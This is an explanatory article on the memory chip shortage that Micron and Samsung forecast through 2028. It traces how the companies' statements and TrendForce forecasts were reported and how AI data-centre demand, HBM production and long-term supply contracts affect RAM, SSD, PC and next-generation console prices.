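# How the Memory Shortage Forecast to Last Through 2028 Affects Prices of RAM, SSDs, PCs and the Next Consoles

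## What memory chips are and how they reach shoppers

On 30 September 2026, the American chipmaker Micron told investors that memory supply would be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, as Swain reported in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (2026). Technology and games sites responded to the warning by forecasting higher RAM and SSD prices before the end of the year and pressure on the prices of the PlayStation 6 and the next Xbox.

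### DRAM and NAND flash

Computers, phones and consoles all use two kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds whatever the device is working on, such as open browser tabs or the current area of a game. It stores each bit as a small charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the data is lost when the power goes off. PC builders know DRAM as RAM and buy it as small circuit boards carrying a row of chips.

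NAND flash keeps its contents without power by trapping charge in insulated cells. This makes it slower than DRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte, so a laptop with 16 GB of DRAM may well have 1,000 GB of NAND. An SSD is a storage drive built from NAND, a controller chip and, in some models, a little DRAM. Phones and consoles also keep their apps and games on NAND.

All types of DRAM use similar memory cells and differ mainly in how data travels between the chip and the processor. DDR5 is the current standard for PCs and servers. It usually comes on plug-in modules, so desktop owners can add more. Phones and thin laptops use LPDDR, a low-power type. Graphics processors, which need a lot of data at once and can tolerate slightly longer delays, use GDDR6 and its successor, GDDR7. The newest graphics cards mostly use GDDR7. Sony's and Microsoft's current home consoles use GDDR6 for nearly everything.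 A PlayStation 5 has a single 16 GB pool for both game logic and graphics, and the owner can't expand it.

HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor. Micron began shipping the newest generation, HBM4, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI platform in March 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Shoppers don't buy HBM themselves, but it matters to them because the same companies make it from the same kind of silicon wafer as other memory chips, and those companies are shifting factory capacity away from consumer products to meet demand from AI servers.

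The memory industry calls all DRAM other than HBM "conventional DRAM". This includes the DDR5 in data centres as well as the memory in PCs and consoles. Conventional DRAM prices rose in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because North American cloud companies ordered more server modules, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A price forecast for conventional DRAM therefore only partly reflects the RAM sold in shops.

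### Who makes the chips, and who counts them

Most of the figures in news stories about memory come from a few research firms. TrendForce, in Taiwan, ranks memory makers by revenue each quarter and forecasts the prices that large buyers will pay. Its forecasts usually give the change from one quarter to the next. These changes compound, so a 15% rise every quarter comes to about 75% over a year. Counterpoint Research also tracks makers' revenue and the number of bits they ship. IDC tracks finished devices, including how many PCs companies ship and their average price.

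Three companies make most of the world's DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, and Micron. They took 87% of the industry's $192.6 billion in DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq. CXMT of China comes fourth. Counterpoint put its share at 9%, down from 10% a quarter earlier, according to *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. Nanya and Winbond, two small Taiwanese makers, sell mostly older types.

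The same three companies also make NAND, as do Kioxia of Japan, Sandisk of the United States and YMTC of China. Together, the six hold almost the entire NAND market.

| Maker | Share of DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of NAND revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 38% | 28% |
| SK Hynix | 29% | 19% |
| Micron | 21% | about 14% |
| Kioxia | – | 15% |
| YMTC | – | 13% |
| Sandisk | – | 9–11% |
| CXMT | 9% | – |

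The DRAM column and most of the NAND column use Counterpoint's figures, with the NAND figures taken from Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026). Micron's NAND share is calculated from TrendForce revenue figures in 박's *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점* (2026). Samsung's revenue there is $28 billion, or 27.9% of the market, so the whole market is about $100 billion, of which Micron sold a little over $14.5 billion. The same method gives Sandisk 11%. However, Choi reports that Sandisk lost two points of share in the quarter, and its earlier share was 11% in Counterpoint Research's *Global NAND Memory Market Share* (2026), so 9% is also possible.

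Some published rankings omit YMTC. TrendForce's list of the top five NAND makers covers only publicly listed companies, as IT之家 explained in *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026), and YMTC isn't one. That's a large omission for anyone interested in consumer drives. Choi gives YMTC 16% of all NAND bits shipped but only 13% of the revenue, because it sells mostly outside the server market, at lower prices. Samsung, by contrast, has 24% of the bits and 28% of the revenue.

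Revenue shares can also swing without much change in who makes the chips. SK Hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 25% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, then rose to 29% the next quarter. Long-term contracts caused part of the drop by holding down its prices while its rivals' prices rose, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*.

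The average selling price of memory is revenue divided by bits sold, so it rises whenever a maker shifts toward expensive products, even if no individual product's price increases. SK Hynix's average NAND price rose by just over 20% in the third quarter of 2026 while shipments stayed flat, which Choi attributes to a shift toward SSDs for data centres.

### Two routes to a shop

A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, which holds 2 GB, starts as one of many hundreds on a silicon wafer in a factory run by a company such as SK Hynix. It can then reach a shopper in two ways.

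On the first route, SK Hynix sells the chip to a module maker, a company such as Kingston or Corsair that owns no memory factory. The module maker solders eight of these chips to a board to make a 16 GB stick of RAM, tests and brands it, and sells it to a distributor or a shop. SSDs reach shops in much the same way, except that module makers often buy NAND as whole wafers and arrange for the chips to be cut and packaged. Some memory makers skip the module maker, as Samsung does when it sells SSDs under its own name.

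On the second route, the chip goes to a company that puts it in a device. PC makers such as Lenovo and Dell buy memory in bulk and install it at the factory. Sony does the same for the PlayStation 5, which has 16 GB of memory made up of eight 2 GB GDDR6 chips. The shopper sees one price for the whole laptop or console, with no separate price for the memory.

Large buyers on either route mostly pay a contract price negotiated with the memory maker, usually for one quarter. The talks can run well into that quarter. Buyers and makers were still negotiating fourth-quarter server memory prices on 29 October 2025, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). Many large buyers now also have multi-year agreements, some with a price ceiling. TrendForce estimates that such ceilings cover nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy, Evertiq reported.

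The spot price is the price of chips that traders sell for immediate delivery, outside any contract, and it can change daily. Buyers who run short will pay extra on the spot market, and traders with too much stock will sell it there at a discount, so spot prices tend to change direction before contract prices do, and to swing further. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes large buyers moving away from spot purchases toward long-term agreements, which makes spot prices a weaker guide than they used to be to what those buyers pay. A headline about a sudden fall in "DRAM prices" may refer only to this thinly traded market.

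The retail price is what the shopper pays for the finished kit, drive or device. It depends on the chips inside, which the seller may have bought months earlier at a different price. When chip prices rise, a shop with plenty of stock can hold its price for a while, or raise it at once because it knows what the next delivery will cost. Unlike chip prices, retail prices are limited by what households will spend, so they can stall while chip prices keep climbing for some time. By October 2026, NAND wafers had reached record prices that shops were struggling to pass on, and module makers had begun to buy more cautiously, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). In the same forecast, TrendForce expected data-centre buying to push NAND contract prices up another 15–20% during the quarter.

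### The bill of materials

A rise in chip prices affects a product more when chips make up a larger share of the cost of its parts. Suppose the parts in a laptop cost $500 in total, known as its bill of materials, and memory and storage make up $100 of that. If chip prices rise by 50%, the bill of materials rises by $50, or 10%. A stick of RAM is little more than DRAM chips on a board, so the same increase raises the cost of its parts by nearly 50%. This is why RAM and SSDs can double in price while PC prices rise much less. Swain cites IDC's June forecast that average PC prices would rise 17% over 2026.

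Counterpoint puts the average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit, according to 凤凰网科技. At that price, the 16 GB (128 gigabits) of memory in a machine would cost about $243. The average covers every type of DRAM and every kind of buyer, and companies such as Sony and Lenovo negotiate their own prices, so the actual cost for any one product could be quite different. Still, roughly $243 is a large part of the total cost of a console or a mid-priced laptop.

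The company then has to respond to the extra cost by raising the retail price, accepting a smaller profit, or putting less memory in the product. Evertiq reported that PC brands were already fitting smaller SSDs to mainstream models by October 2026.

### Micron's calendar

TrendForce, Counterpoint and most news stories use calendar quarters, in which the fourth runs from October to December. Micron's financial year ends around the start of September, so its 30 September call, announced as the "fiscal fourth quarter" call (Micron, 2026), covered summer sales. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026) that this quarter closed on 3 September and that the next one, the first of fiscal 2027, covers September to November. Because Micron had closed its third quarter on 28 May, the fourth lasted fourteen weeks, one more than usual, and the extra week slightly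 inflates its revenue.

The mismatch also affects TrendForce's market shares, which compare Micron's June-to-August sales with its rivals' July-to-September sales. TrendForce's third-quarter figures for Micron, $39.75 billion from DRAM and a little over $14.5 billion from NAND, add up almost exactly to the $54.23 billion that Micron reported for its fiscal fourth quarter. With prices rising month by month, the comparison probably makes Micron look a little smaller than it is.

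Readers can easily confuse the two sets of "fourth quarter" price rises that Swain's article gives a few lines apart. Micron's own prices had already risen by early September, by a percentage in the high teens for DRAM and about 30% for NAND. TrendForce's figures, 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND, were a forecast for October to December.

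## Who said what in the October 2026 warnings

Most of the October headlines about a memory shortage through 2028 stem from one Micron earnings call. Micron scheduled it for 2:30 p.m. Mountain time on Wednesday 30 September, when it was already 1 October in Asia. Many English-language sites covered the call a day later, so reports are often dated 1 October.

Samsung had given its own warning in July. Neither company said that RAM would see "meaningful price increases" before the end of 2026 or that the shortage would last "another three years", though both claims were widely repeated.

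### Micron's outlook for 2027 and 2028

Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chairman and chief executive, expected supply of "memory and storage" to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026, according to Micron's prepared remarks for the call, which Swain quotes. Mehrotra added that Micron did "not have line of sight" to when supply and demand would balance again, even with all the new factory space that memory makers are planning. VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "In calendar 2027 as well as 2028, we see demand exceeding supply."

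Micron's forecast covers two years, and the company declined to guess what happens afterwards. Mehrotra didn't say the shortage will end in 2028. The forecast is for "memory and storage", which includes the NAND flash in SSDs as well as RAM, the word most headlines used.

Accounts differ slightly on the dates. The most detailed one, 鲍's *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* for the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that Mehrotra spoke of fiscal 2027 and 2028, which would end the forecast about four months earlier. Swain's quotation is more reliable because it is in the original English and uses the word "calendar".

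According to 鲍, Mehrotra explained that demand is growing faster than supply can and that customers keep asking for more. Demand had strengthened further since Micron's previous call in June, when the company already expected tight supply beyond 2027 (Li, 2026, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*).

New factories will take a while to help. Swain quotes Mehrotra as saying that a new plant's production becomes more meaningful "a few quarters after initial output". VGC reports that Micron plans to bring new factories online in 2028, so a plant that made its first chips in the middle of that year would add little to supply before 2029. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion on plants and equipment in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half. 鲍 reports that most of the increase will pay for buildings rather than machines, and Micron must equip those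 buildings before they can produce chips.

Micron also has customers committed to buying more than 75% of what it will make in 2027, and most of its sales talks now concern 2028. Many of these customers have signed what Micron calls strategic customer agreements, multiyear "take-or-pay" contracts that require them to pay for the agreed volume whether or not they take the chips. Micron has signed 26 of these agreements, some running to 2031, and has about $150 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

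The 75% may include memory for consumer products, because phone and PC makers can sign supply contracts too. Companies without a contract have less memory left to compete for.

Micron benefits when customers believe this forecast, since buyers who fear a shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. VGC also reports that a class action lawsuit accuses Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix of working together to restrict supply and raise prices. That is an allegation, but it's another reason not to treat the three companies as neutral forecasters.

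On the other hand, Micron's customers have made financial commitments of $32 billion under the agreements, most of it in cash deposits, according to 鲍. Some of this already appears in Micron's accounts. 财联社 reports that the company's non-current customer contract liabilities, which are payments for goods it will deliver more than a year later, rose from $568 million to $12.9 billion in one quarter. The buyers evidently take the risk of a shortage seriously, though they could be wrong about 2028.

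### "Much higher prices"

According to VGC, Mehrotra said that Micron had already sold most of the memory it expects to make in 2027, and that customers would pay "much higher prices" than in 2026. VGC took its quotations from The Register, a British technology site, which had added its own description of Mehrotra as celebrating those prices. VGC used "celebrates" in its headline on 2 October, and Heather (2026), in *RAM shortages to worsen and drive ‘much higher prices’ in 2027*, repeated it for Nintendo fans the same day.

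The customers are companies that buy chips under contract. According to 鲍, Mehrotra said Micron had agreed contracts for most of its 2027 supply of HBM, the memory for AI processors, at prices far above those of 2026. 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, reports the same. Both accounts are so close to VGC's sentence that "much higher prices" could well refer to HBM alone.

Micron's profit forecast is a better clue to what it expects for memory prices in general. The company told investors that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would be about 86.25% in the quarter from September to November. Mark Murphy, the chief financial officer, said this would be the lowest margin of the 2027 financial year, according to 鲍. A company can't easily raise its margin while its prices are falling unless its costs fall faster, so Micron apparently expects its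 average prices to hold or rise until about September 2027. The margin forecast doesn't show what will happen to the price of any particular product, and a shift toward more profitable chips could also raise the margin.

### Micron's record quarter

The results Micron released with its outlook show how much prices had already risen. Revenue for the quarter that ended on 3 September was $54.2 billion, up from $41.5 billion in the previous quarter and $11.3 billion a year earlier. In June, Micron had predicted $50 billion, give or take $1 billion, so revenue beat the top of that range by more than $3 billion. The quarter's extra week can't explain the surprise, because Micron knew about it when it made the prediction.

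24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports an adjusted gross margin of 87.0%, up from 45.7% a year earlier. Together with the revenue figures, those margins imply that the cost of making what Micron sold rose roughly 15%, from about $6.1 billion to $7.1 billion, while revenue nearly quintupled. Micron can't have shipped anything like five times as much memory for 15% more money, so most of the revenue increase must have come from higher prices, and some from a shift toward more expensive products.

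Micron's fourth-quarter net profit was $37.7 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Micron Technology Profit Climbs In Q4* (2026). The headline of Morales's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* (2026) gave a much larger figure, more than $53 billion in quarterly profit, and a "record 86.25% gross margin". Those numbers match Micron's forecast for the following quarter, since 86.25% of the predicted $61.5 billion in revenue is $53 billion. That would be gross profit, before research, administration and tax, and Micron hadn't earned it yet.

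Investors took the news calmly. Micron's shares rose about 2% after the results and then gave up the gain, 财联社 reports. They had jumped more than 13% after the June results. The shares had already risen 273% since the start of the year, so investors had probably expected something like this.

### What the results show about phones and PCs

Micron's mobile and client unit sells memory for phones and PCs. It brought in 24% of the company's revenue in the quarter. These are 财联社's figures for all four units:

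| Micron unit | Revenue | Change from previous quarter | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core data centre | $18.0 billion | +56% | 90% |
| Cloud memory | $16.3 billion | +18% | 83% |
| Mobile and client | $13.1 billion | +14% | 90% |
| Automotive and embedded | $6.8 billion | +47% | 84% |

A 90% gross margin means that phone and PC makers paid Micron about ten times what the memory cost to make. That margin was as high as in Micron's core data centre unit and higher than in cloud memory, so low margins can't explain why the phone and PC unit grew more slowly than the others.

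The unit probably shipped less memory than in the previous quarter. Its revenue grew only 14%, even with the extra week, which implies a fall in volume if prices for phone and PC memory rose about as much as Micron's prices overall (high teens for DRAM, about 30% for NAND). Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* describes the same pattern, with the client business as the only Micron unit to ship less memory. Its 88% differs from the 90% in the September results, so it may cover a different quarter or measure profit differently.

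Phone and PC makers may have ordered less because prices were so high, or Micron may have given more of its output to data centres. The revenue figures don't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to shoppers because weak demand would eventually limit how far prices can rise, while diverted supply would push them up further.

### Samsung's warning came in July

On 3 October, TweakTown's *RAM shortages to last through 2028, Samsung and Micron reiterate* (2026) covered the two companies together. Samsung's matching statement came from Jaejune Kim, an executive vice president in its memory business, on the company's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026. On 30 July, Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reported Kim's forecast that the shortage would be more severe in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028.

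Samsung made almost the same forecast as Micron two months earlier, although the October headline could suggest that it had only just reached that conclusion. TweakTown's word "reiterate" could mean that Samsung repeated the warning around the time of Micron's call, but Kim's statement is the one with a named speaker, an occasion and a date.

Samsung was also selling long contracts at the time. Chen reports that it was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multiyear agreements. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* that it had signed five-year deals with five large data centre customers and was close to signing five more. Samsung had the same commercial interest as Micron in persuading buyers that memory would stay scarce.

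The wording loosened as the story spread. Amir (2026) covered it for TechRadar on 3 August in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*. "Until 2028" could mean that the shortage ends in January of that year, whereas Kim's "through 2028" extends it to December. Another TechRadar article, *Samsung's latest report suggests the RAM crisis is only just getting started*, also circulated under a headline in which Samsung only "hints" at shortages through 2028, although Kim's forecast was firmer.

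By the end of October, SK Hynix had also warned of a long shortage. Samsung and SK Hynix both expected shortages to last for years despite higher spending on factories, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*. They blamed AI demand and increasingly complex manufacturing processes, which slow the opening of new capacity. The three companies that make most of the world's DRAM now broadly agree that the shortage will last, though all three profit from it.

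### How robots and consoles entered the story

TechRadar's *Fed up of AI eating all the RAM?*, published on 1 October, correctly reported the main point of Micron's outlook, that the company expected worse shortages in 2027 and 2028. The article drew on the hardware site Wccftech and a post on X by the portfolio manager Eric Jhonsa. Its headline also warned that robots could each need more than 200 GB of memory by 2030.

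According to 鲍, Mehrotra gave the 200 GB figure for self-driving cars at "level 4" and above, which can drive without a human ready to take over. Such cars typically have more than 200 GB of memory and several terabytes of storage, about ten times as much as cars with today's more limited systems. Mehrotra expected humanoid robots to need similar amounts and thought such machines would become an important source of demand by the end of the decade. TechRadar's version fairly extends that, but it has no bearing on RAM kit prices in 2026 or 2027.

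The next day, VGC connected the shortage to consoles. After quoting Mehrotra on supply, it listed companies that had already raised hardware prices, including Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo, and mentioned analysts who think a PlayStation 6 would cost at least $1,000. The connection is sensible, because consoles contain both DRAM and NAND, but it comes from VGC and the analysts, and VGC quotes nothing from Micron about consoles.

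On 3 October, TweakTown wrote in its article summary that shortages would last through at least 2028, "both Micron and Samsung reiterate", and were "likely to impact the PS6 & Project Helix". Project Helix is Microsoft's name for its next Xbox. The claim about the consoles is best read as TweakTown's own inference, although the wording could easily suggest that it came from the two memory makers. The statements by Mehrotra and Kim concern the memory market as a whole and name no console.

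It's reasonable to infer that the shortage could raise the prices of the next consoles, since it would make memory more expensive for most buyers and a new console needs a lot of it. But Mehrotra and Kim didn't say what Sony or Microsoft had agreed to pay for memory, how much memory either console would have, or how much of the extra cost the companies would pass on.

### "Meaningful price increases" and "another three years"

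On 6 October, TechRadar's *RAM to see 'meaningful price increases' before 2026 is out* attributed "meaningful price increases" to TrendForce and explained that demand from American cloud companies was pushing up prices for the last quarter of the year.

TrendForce's forecast, published on the day of Micron's call, is the only one of the warnings that covers the months just before Christmas. It predicts a 10–15% rise for the quarter in contract prices of conventional DRAM, not in shop prices. Swain reports that TrendForce also said price increases were slowing. "Meaningful" is a fair description of a rise that size, but a shopper who saw only TechRadar's headline wouldn't know that prices had been rising faster before.

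The other claim came from an unnamed employee of the Chinese memory maker YMTC, who told The Wire China that the company expected the worldwide shortage to last "at least another three years". Jukan, who works at the analyst firm Citrini Research, posted about the report on X. TweakTown reported on the post, and TechRadar then reported on TweakTown's story.

TechRadar kept the quotation intact but presented it as a forecast about RAM. The YMTC employee had spoken of memory in general, and the company is best known for NAND. Three years from autumn 2026 is autumn 2029, which TechRadar rounded up to 2030.

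The bigger weakness is that the estimate comes from an unnamed employee, whose description of what the company expects is weaker evidence than an executive's statement to investors. Because the employee's job title isn't given either, readers can't tell whether the employee had seen the company's internal forecasts or was repeating colleagues' opinions. The estimate covers a later period than Micron's and Samsung's statements and doesn't contradict them, since neither company has said that the shortage will end after 2028.

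### The claims side by side

The dates below are those of the original statement where one is available, and otherwise those of the report.

| Claim | Speaker | Date (2026) | Product | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply will be much tighter than in 2026 | Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron | 30 September | DRAM and NAND | 2027 and 2028 | Company statement |
| No "line of sight" to balance | Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron | 30 September | DRAM and NAND | No end date | Company statement |
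| Customers will pay "much higher prices" | Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron, via The Register and VGC | 30 September | Memory already sold under contract, possibly HBM | 2027 | Company statement |
| Shortage will worsen in 2027 and persist through 2028 | Jaejune Kim, Samsung | Reported 30 July | Memory in general | 2027 and 2028 | Company statement |
| RAM will see "meaningful price increases" | TrendForce, via TechRadar | Reported 6 October | RAM | October to December 2026 | Analyst's forecast |
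| Shortage will last "at least another three years" | Unnamed YMTC employee, via The Wire China | Reported 6 October | Memory in general | To late 2029 or beyond | Employee's account of the company's view |
| PS6 will cost at least $1,000 | Unnamed analysts, via VGC | Reported 2 October | PlayStation 6 | At launch | Analysts' speculation |
| Shortage is likely to affect the PS6 and Project Helix | TweakTown | 3 October | Next consoles | Not stated | Outlet's inference |

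Despite the many headlines in the first week of October, the claims about how long the shortage will last come from two companies and one anonymous employee of a third, and all three companies sell memory. More articles about Micron's call don't make its forecast more likely to be right.

For someone deciding whether to buy a RAM kit before the new year, TrendForce's quarterly forecast and current shop prices are more useful than warnings about 2028. The 2028 forecasts matter more to someone saving for a PlayStation 6, but they only concern the cost of one set of parts. Neither Micron nor Samsung has forecast the price of the console.

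## Why AI servers leave less memory for consumer products

Memory makers are producing more each year, but data centres are taking much of the increase. In June 2026, Micron expected the industry's shipments that year, measured in bits, to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage for DRAM and about 20% for NAND (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026, a transcript of its results call). Together with its figure for 2025, that implies DRAM shipments would grow by about half in two years. Micron expected shipments to data centres to more than double over the same period.

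That leaves little growth for other buyers. If data centres took half of all DRAM in 2024, they would have absorbed the whole increase since then, leaving phones, PCs, consoles and cars with the same amount as before. If their 2024 share was 40%, the other buyers would have at most about 17% more.

### Three gigabytes of DDR5 for one of HBM

A memory factory can process only a limited number of wafers a month because its cleanroom, the dust-free hall that holds the machines, has a fixed size. A manufacturer can fit more memory on each wafer by shrinking the cells, and Micron expected its newest manufacturing process to provide most of its DRAM growth in 2026. But these upgrades increase output more slowly than they used to, and to grow further a manufacturer needs a new building, which takes years.

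A wafer used for HBM can't be used for DDR5, and HBM needs more silicon for the same capacity. Its chips are larger, partly because they need thousands of vertical connections to the other chips in the stack, and one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack. The industry calls the difference in silicon per gigabyte the "trade ratio". Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put it at 3 to 1, meaning that a gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer area as three gigabytes of DDR5.

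Suppose a factory makes 100 wafers of DDR5, and each yields 900 working chips of 2 GB, or 1,800 GB in all. The company then moves 10 of those wafers to HBM:

| | All DDR5 | 10 wafers moved, ratio 3:1 | 10 wafers moved, ratio 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | 180,000 GB | 162,000 GB | 162,000 GB |
| HBM | 0 | 6,000 GB | 4,500 GB |
| Total | 180,000 GB | 168,000 GB | 166,500 GB |

At 3 to 1, the move removes 18,000 GB of DDR5, enough for 1,125 sticks of 16 GB, and adds 6,000 GB of HBM. The 900 chips are an illustration, and real yields vary by product and factory. Whatever the number of chips, moving a tenth of the wafers removes a tenth of the DDR5 and adds a third of that amount as HBM.

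The 4-to-1 column matters because Micron also said the ratio rises with each generation of HBM. It gave the 3-to-1 figure in December 2025, before its HBM4 had reached volume production, so the ratio for the newest chips may already be higher. At 4 to 1, supplying the same 6,000 GB of HBM would reduce DDR5 output by 24,000 GB instead of 18,000 GB.

HBM production will probably use more wafers for some time. According to 鲍, Micron expects demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for conventional DRAM until 2028. Micron forecasts that the whole HBM market will grow from $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, although higher prices account for part of that increase. It is building a plant in Singapore to stack and package HBM, which it expects to add meaningful packaging capacity from the first half of 2027. That would let Micron turn more of its wafers into HBM.

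### Ordinary servers and phone memory

Data centres would compete with consumers for memory even without HBM. An AI agent that writes a program also has to run it, usually on a conventional processor with ordinary DRAM. Micron said in June that this kind of work was adding racks of conventional processors to data centres. It expected sales of traditional servers to grow by a mid-teens percentage in 2026, and sales of AI servers to grow faster.

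Moving DDR5 from desktops to servers carries no 3-to-1 penalty, but desktops still lose one gigabyte for every gigabyte servers gain. Data centres are short of memory too. Micron thought its customers were increasing the DRAM in each server slightly less than planned so that they could ship more machines.

Servers now also use the low-power memory found in phones and thin laptops. Micron described modules for AI systems that allow more than 50 terabytes of it in a single rack, about as much as in 4,000 flagship phones with a typical 12 GB each. Graphics memory also starts on wafers that could be used for other chips, so it is hard to treat any type of DRAM as reserved for consumers.

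### Storage from both directions

NAND has no equivalent of the HBM trade ratio, but two changes are limiting the supply for consumer SSDs. Micron says memory makers are converting cleanroom space from NAND to DRAM, which limits how quickly NAND output can grow. Data centre operators also want more SSDs to replace hard drives and to store the working context of AI models, such as long conversations that a model may have to resume.

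Data centres have quickly become the most important customers for Micron's NAND business. In the quarter to November 2025, data-centre products brought in a little over $1 billion of its $2.7 billion in NAND revenue. Two quarters later, data-centre SSDs alone brought in more than $5 billion of $9.9 billion. Price rises inflate both figures, so this doesn't mean that half of Micron's NAND chips now go to data centres.

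The large cloud companies can also outbid almost anyone for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when it expects their total capital spending to grow by half. The 2027 share looks too high, because it would require the companies to more than double their spending on memory while cutting everything else, including processors and buildings, by about 9% during a construction boom.

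Even 47% is a large share, but a cloud company has good reason to pay it. If it has already bought land, electricity and AI processors, it can't earn anything from them until the memory arrives. Households are under less pressure to buy because they can keep an old laptop for another year.

### Contracts that lock up supply until 2030

Besides paying high prices, data centres can secure memory by reserving it years ahead. Long-term agreements in the industry used to run for one year at a time, as 권 reports in *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속* (2026). Most of Micron's strategic customer agreements run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, and those with car-industry customers generally run for three years.

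Micron described the terms in June, when it had signed 16 of these agreements. They covered roughly 20% of the DRAM and a third of the NAND it expected to sell over the period. Fortune (2026) lists the customers as four large cloud companies, a few medium-sized technology companies and nine smaller automotive suppliers.

The largest agreements set a maximum and a minimum price. For existing products, the maximum is the market price in the second quarter of 2026, when memory was already very expensive. Micron hasn't published the minimum, but said its gross margin at that price would still be well above the margin in its best quarter of any earlier boom.

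Suppose the band has a ceiling of $100 and a floor of $60 for some quantity of memory. If the market price rises to $150, the customer still pays $100, and if it drops to $30, the customer pays $60. The customer owes the money even if it no longer wants the memory. Some smaller agreements fix the price or let it follow the market. The ceilings don't cover future products, such as the successor to DDR5, for which Micron expects to negotiate higher prices.

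The first 16 agreements backed these promises with $22 billion in financial commitments, including about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are payment guarantees from banks. Ansari and Garg (2026) explain in *Micron postQ* that the roughly $100 billion in revenue Micron announced alongside the agreements was the contractual minimum, and that actual sales could be higher.

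At a conference in Austin on 18 November, an interviewer asked Mehrotra to imagine that demand for AI chips fell by 10–15% in 2029 and that a big customer threatened to stop doing business with Micron unless it cancelled the contract. According to 권, Mehrotra replied that the obligations to buy or pay were strong and that customers wouldn't be able to get out of them.

The deposits only partly support that confidence. The $32 billion that customers had committed by the end of September equals about a fifth of Micron's contracted sales, and Micron will return most of the cash in the second half of the contracts. A buyer that backed out of its contract in 2027 or 2028 would have a lot to lose, but by 2029 Micron could be holding much less security than it does now.

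### Who gets the rest

Micron has already sold 75% or more of its 2027 output. The strategic agreements probably cover only part of that, since 鲍 reports that Micron expects them to provide at least 35% of its revenue up to 2030, and perhaps half. Other commitments, such as its HBM contracts, presumably cover the rest.

Unexpected changes in output mostly affect the remaining quarter. For example, Micron might plan to make 100 units of memory and promise 75 of them under contract. If a production problem cuts output to 95, the customers with contracts still receive their 75, and everyone else gets 20 instead of 25. A 5% shortfall for Micron becomes a 20% cut for the buyers without contracts. Similarly, a small amount of unexpected extra output could relieve these buyers quickly.

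Price ceilings also leave less memory for buyers without them. When the market price rises above the ceiling, protected customers have no reason to order less, so other buyers have to cut back further or pay more until demand matches supply.

Module makers are especially exposed to the shortage because they buy much of their supply on short terms. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 15 September 2026) reports comments by Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, about supply notices that module makers had recently received. Han links the expected worsening in 2027 to the long-term agreements that memory makers keep signing. Team Group sells RAM and SSDs, so it would benefit if shoppers hurried to buy, but module makers are also among the first to know when their suppliers cut back.

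A module maker that receives fewer chips can look for more on the spot market or sell fewer kits. Smaller PC and device makers face a similar choice. Their size alone doesn't prevent them from signing long contracts, as the nine automotive suppliers show, but a company that can't predict its sales for 2029 takes a serious risk by promising to pay for memory that year.

The agreements don't necessarily keep shop prices high. GamesRadar+'s *Amidst a lawsuit for RAM price fixing, Micron has signed manufacturing agreements* warned of five more years of high RAM prices and described the customers as brands that sell RAM made with Micron's chips. Going by Fortune's list, at most three of the original 16 could have been such brands. A price floor in a cloud company's contract also doesn't stop RAM kits from getting cheaper. If the market price fell below the floor, the cloud company would still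 have to pay the floor price, but a module maker without a contract could buy at the market price.

### The end of Crucial

Micron used to sell memory directly to PC builders under the Crucial brand. On 3 December 2025, it announced that it would leave that business and stop shipping Crucial products to shops after February 2026. It said the decision would improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. Two weeks later, Mehrotra told investors that Micron still couldn't meet demand in any of its markets.

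After closing Crucial, Micron could sell the chips it had used in Crucial products to PC makers or cloud companies, and it continued to supply memory for PCs and phones. But shoppers lost one of the few RAM brands whose owner made its own chips, and the remaining module makers have to compete for theirs.

Micron's shipments suggest that the shift away from consumer devices had already begun by late 2025. In the quarter to November, its phone and PC unit shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter, even though the company's total DRAM shipments rose slightly. Weak demand is unlikely to explain the drop, because Micron was forecasting growth in both PC and phone sales for the year and warned that a lack of memory might hold back PC shipments in 2026.

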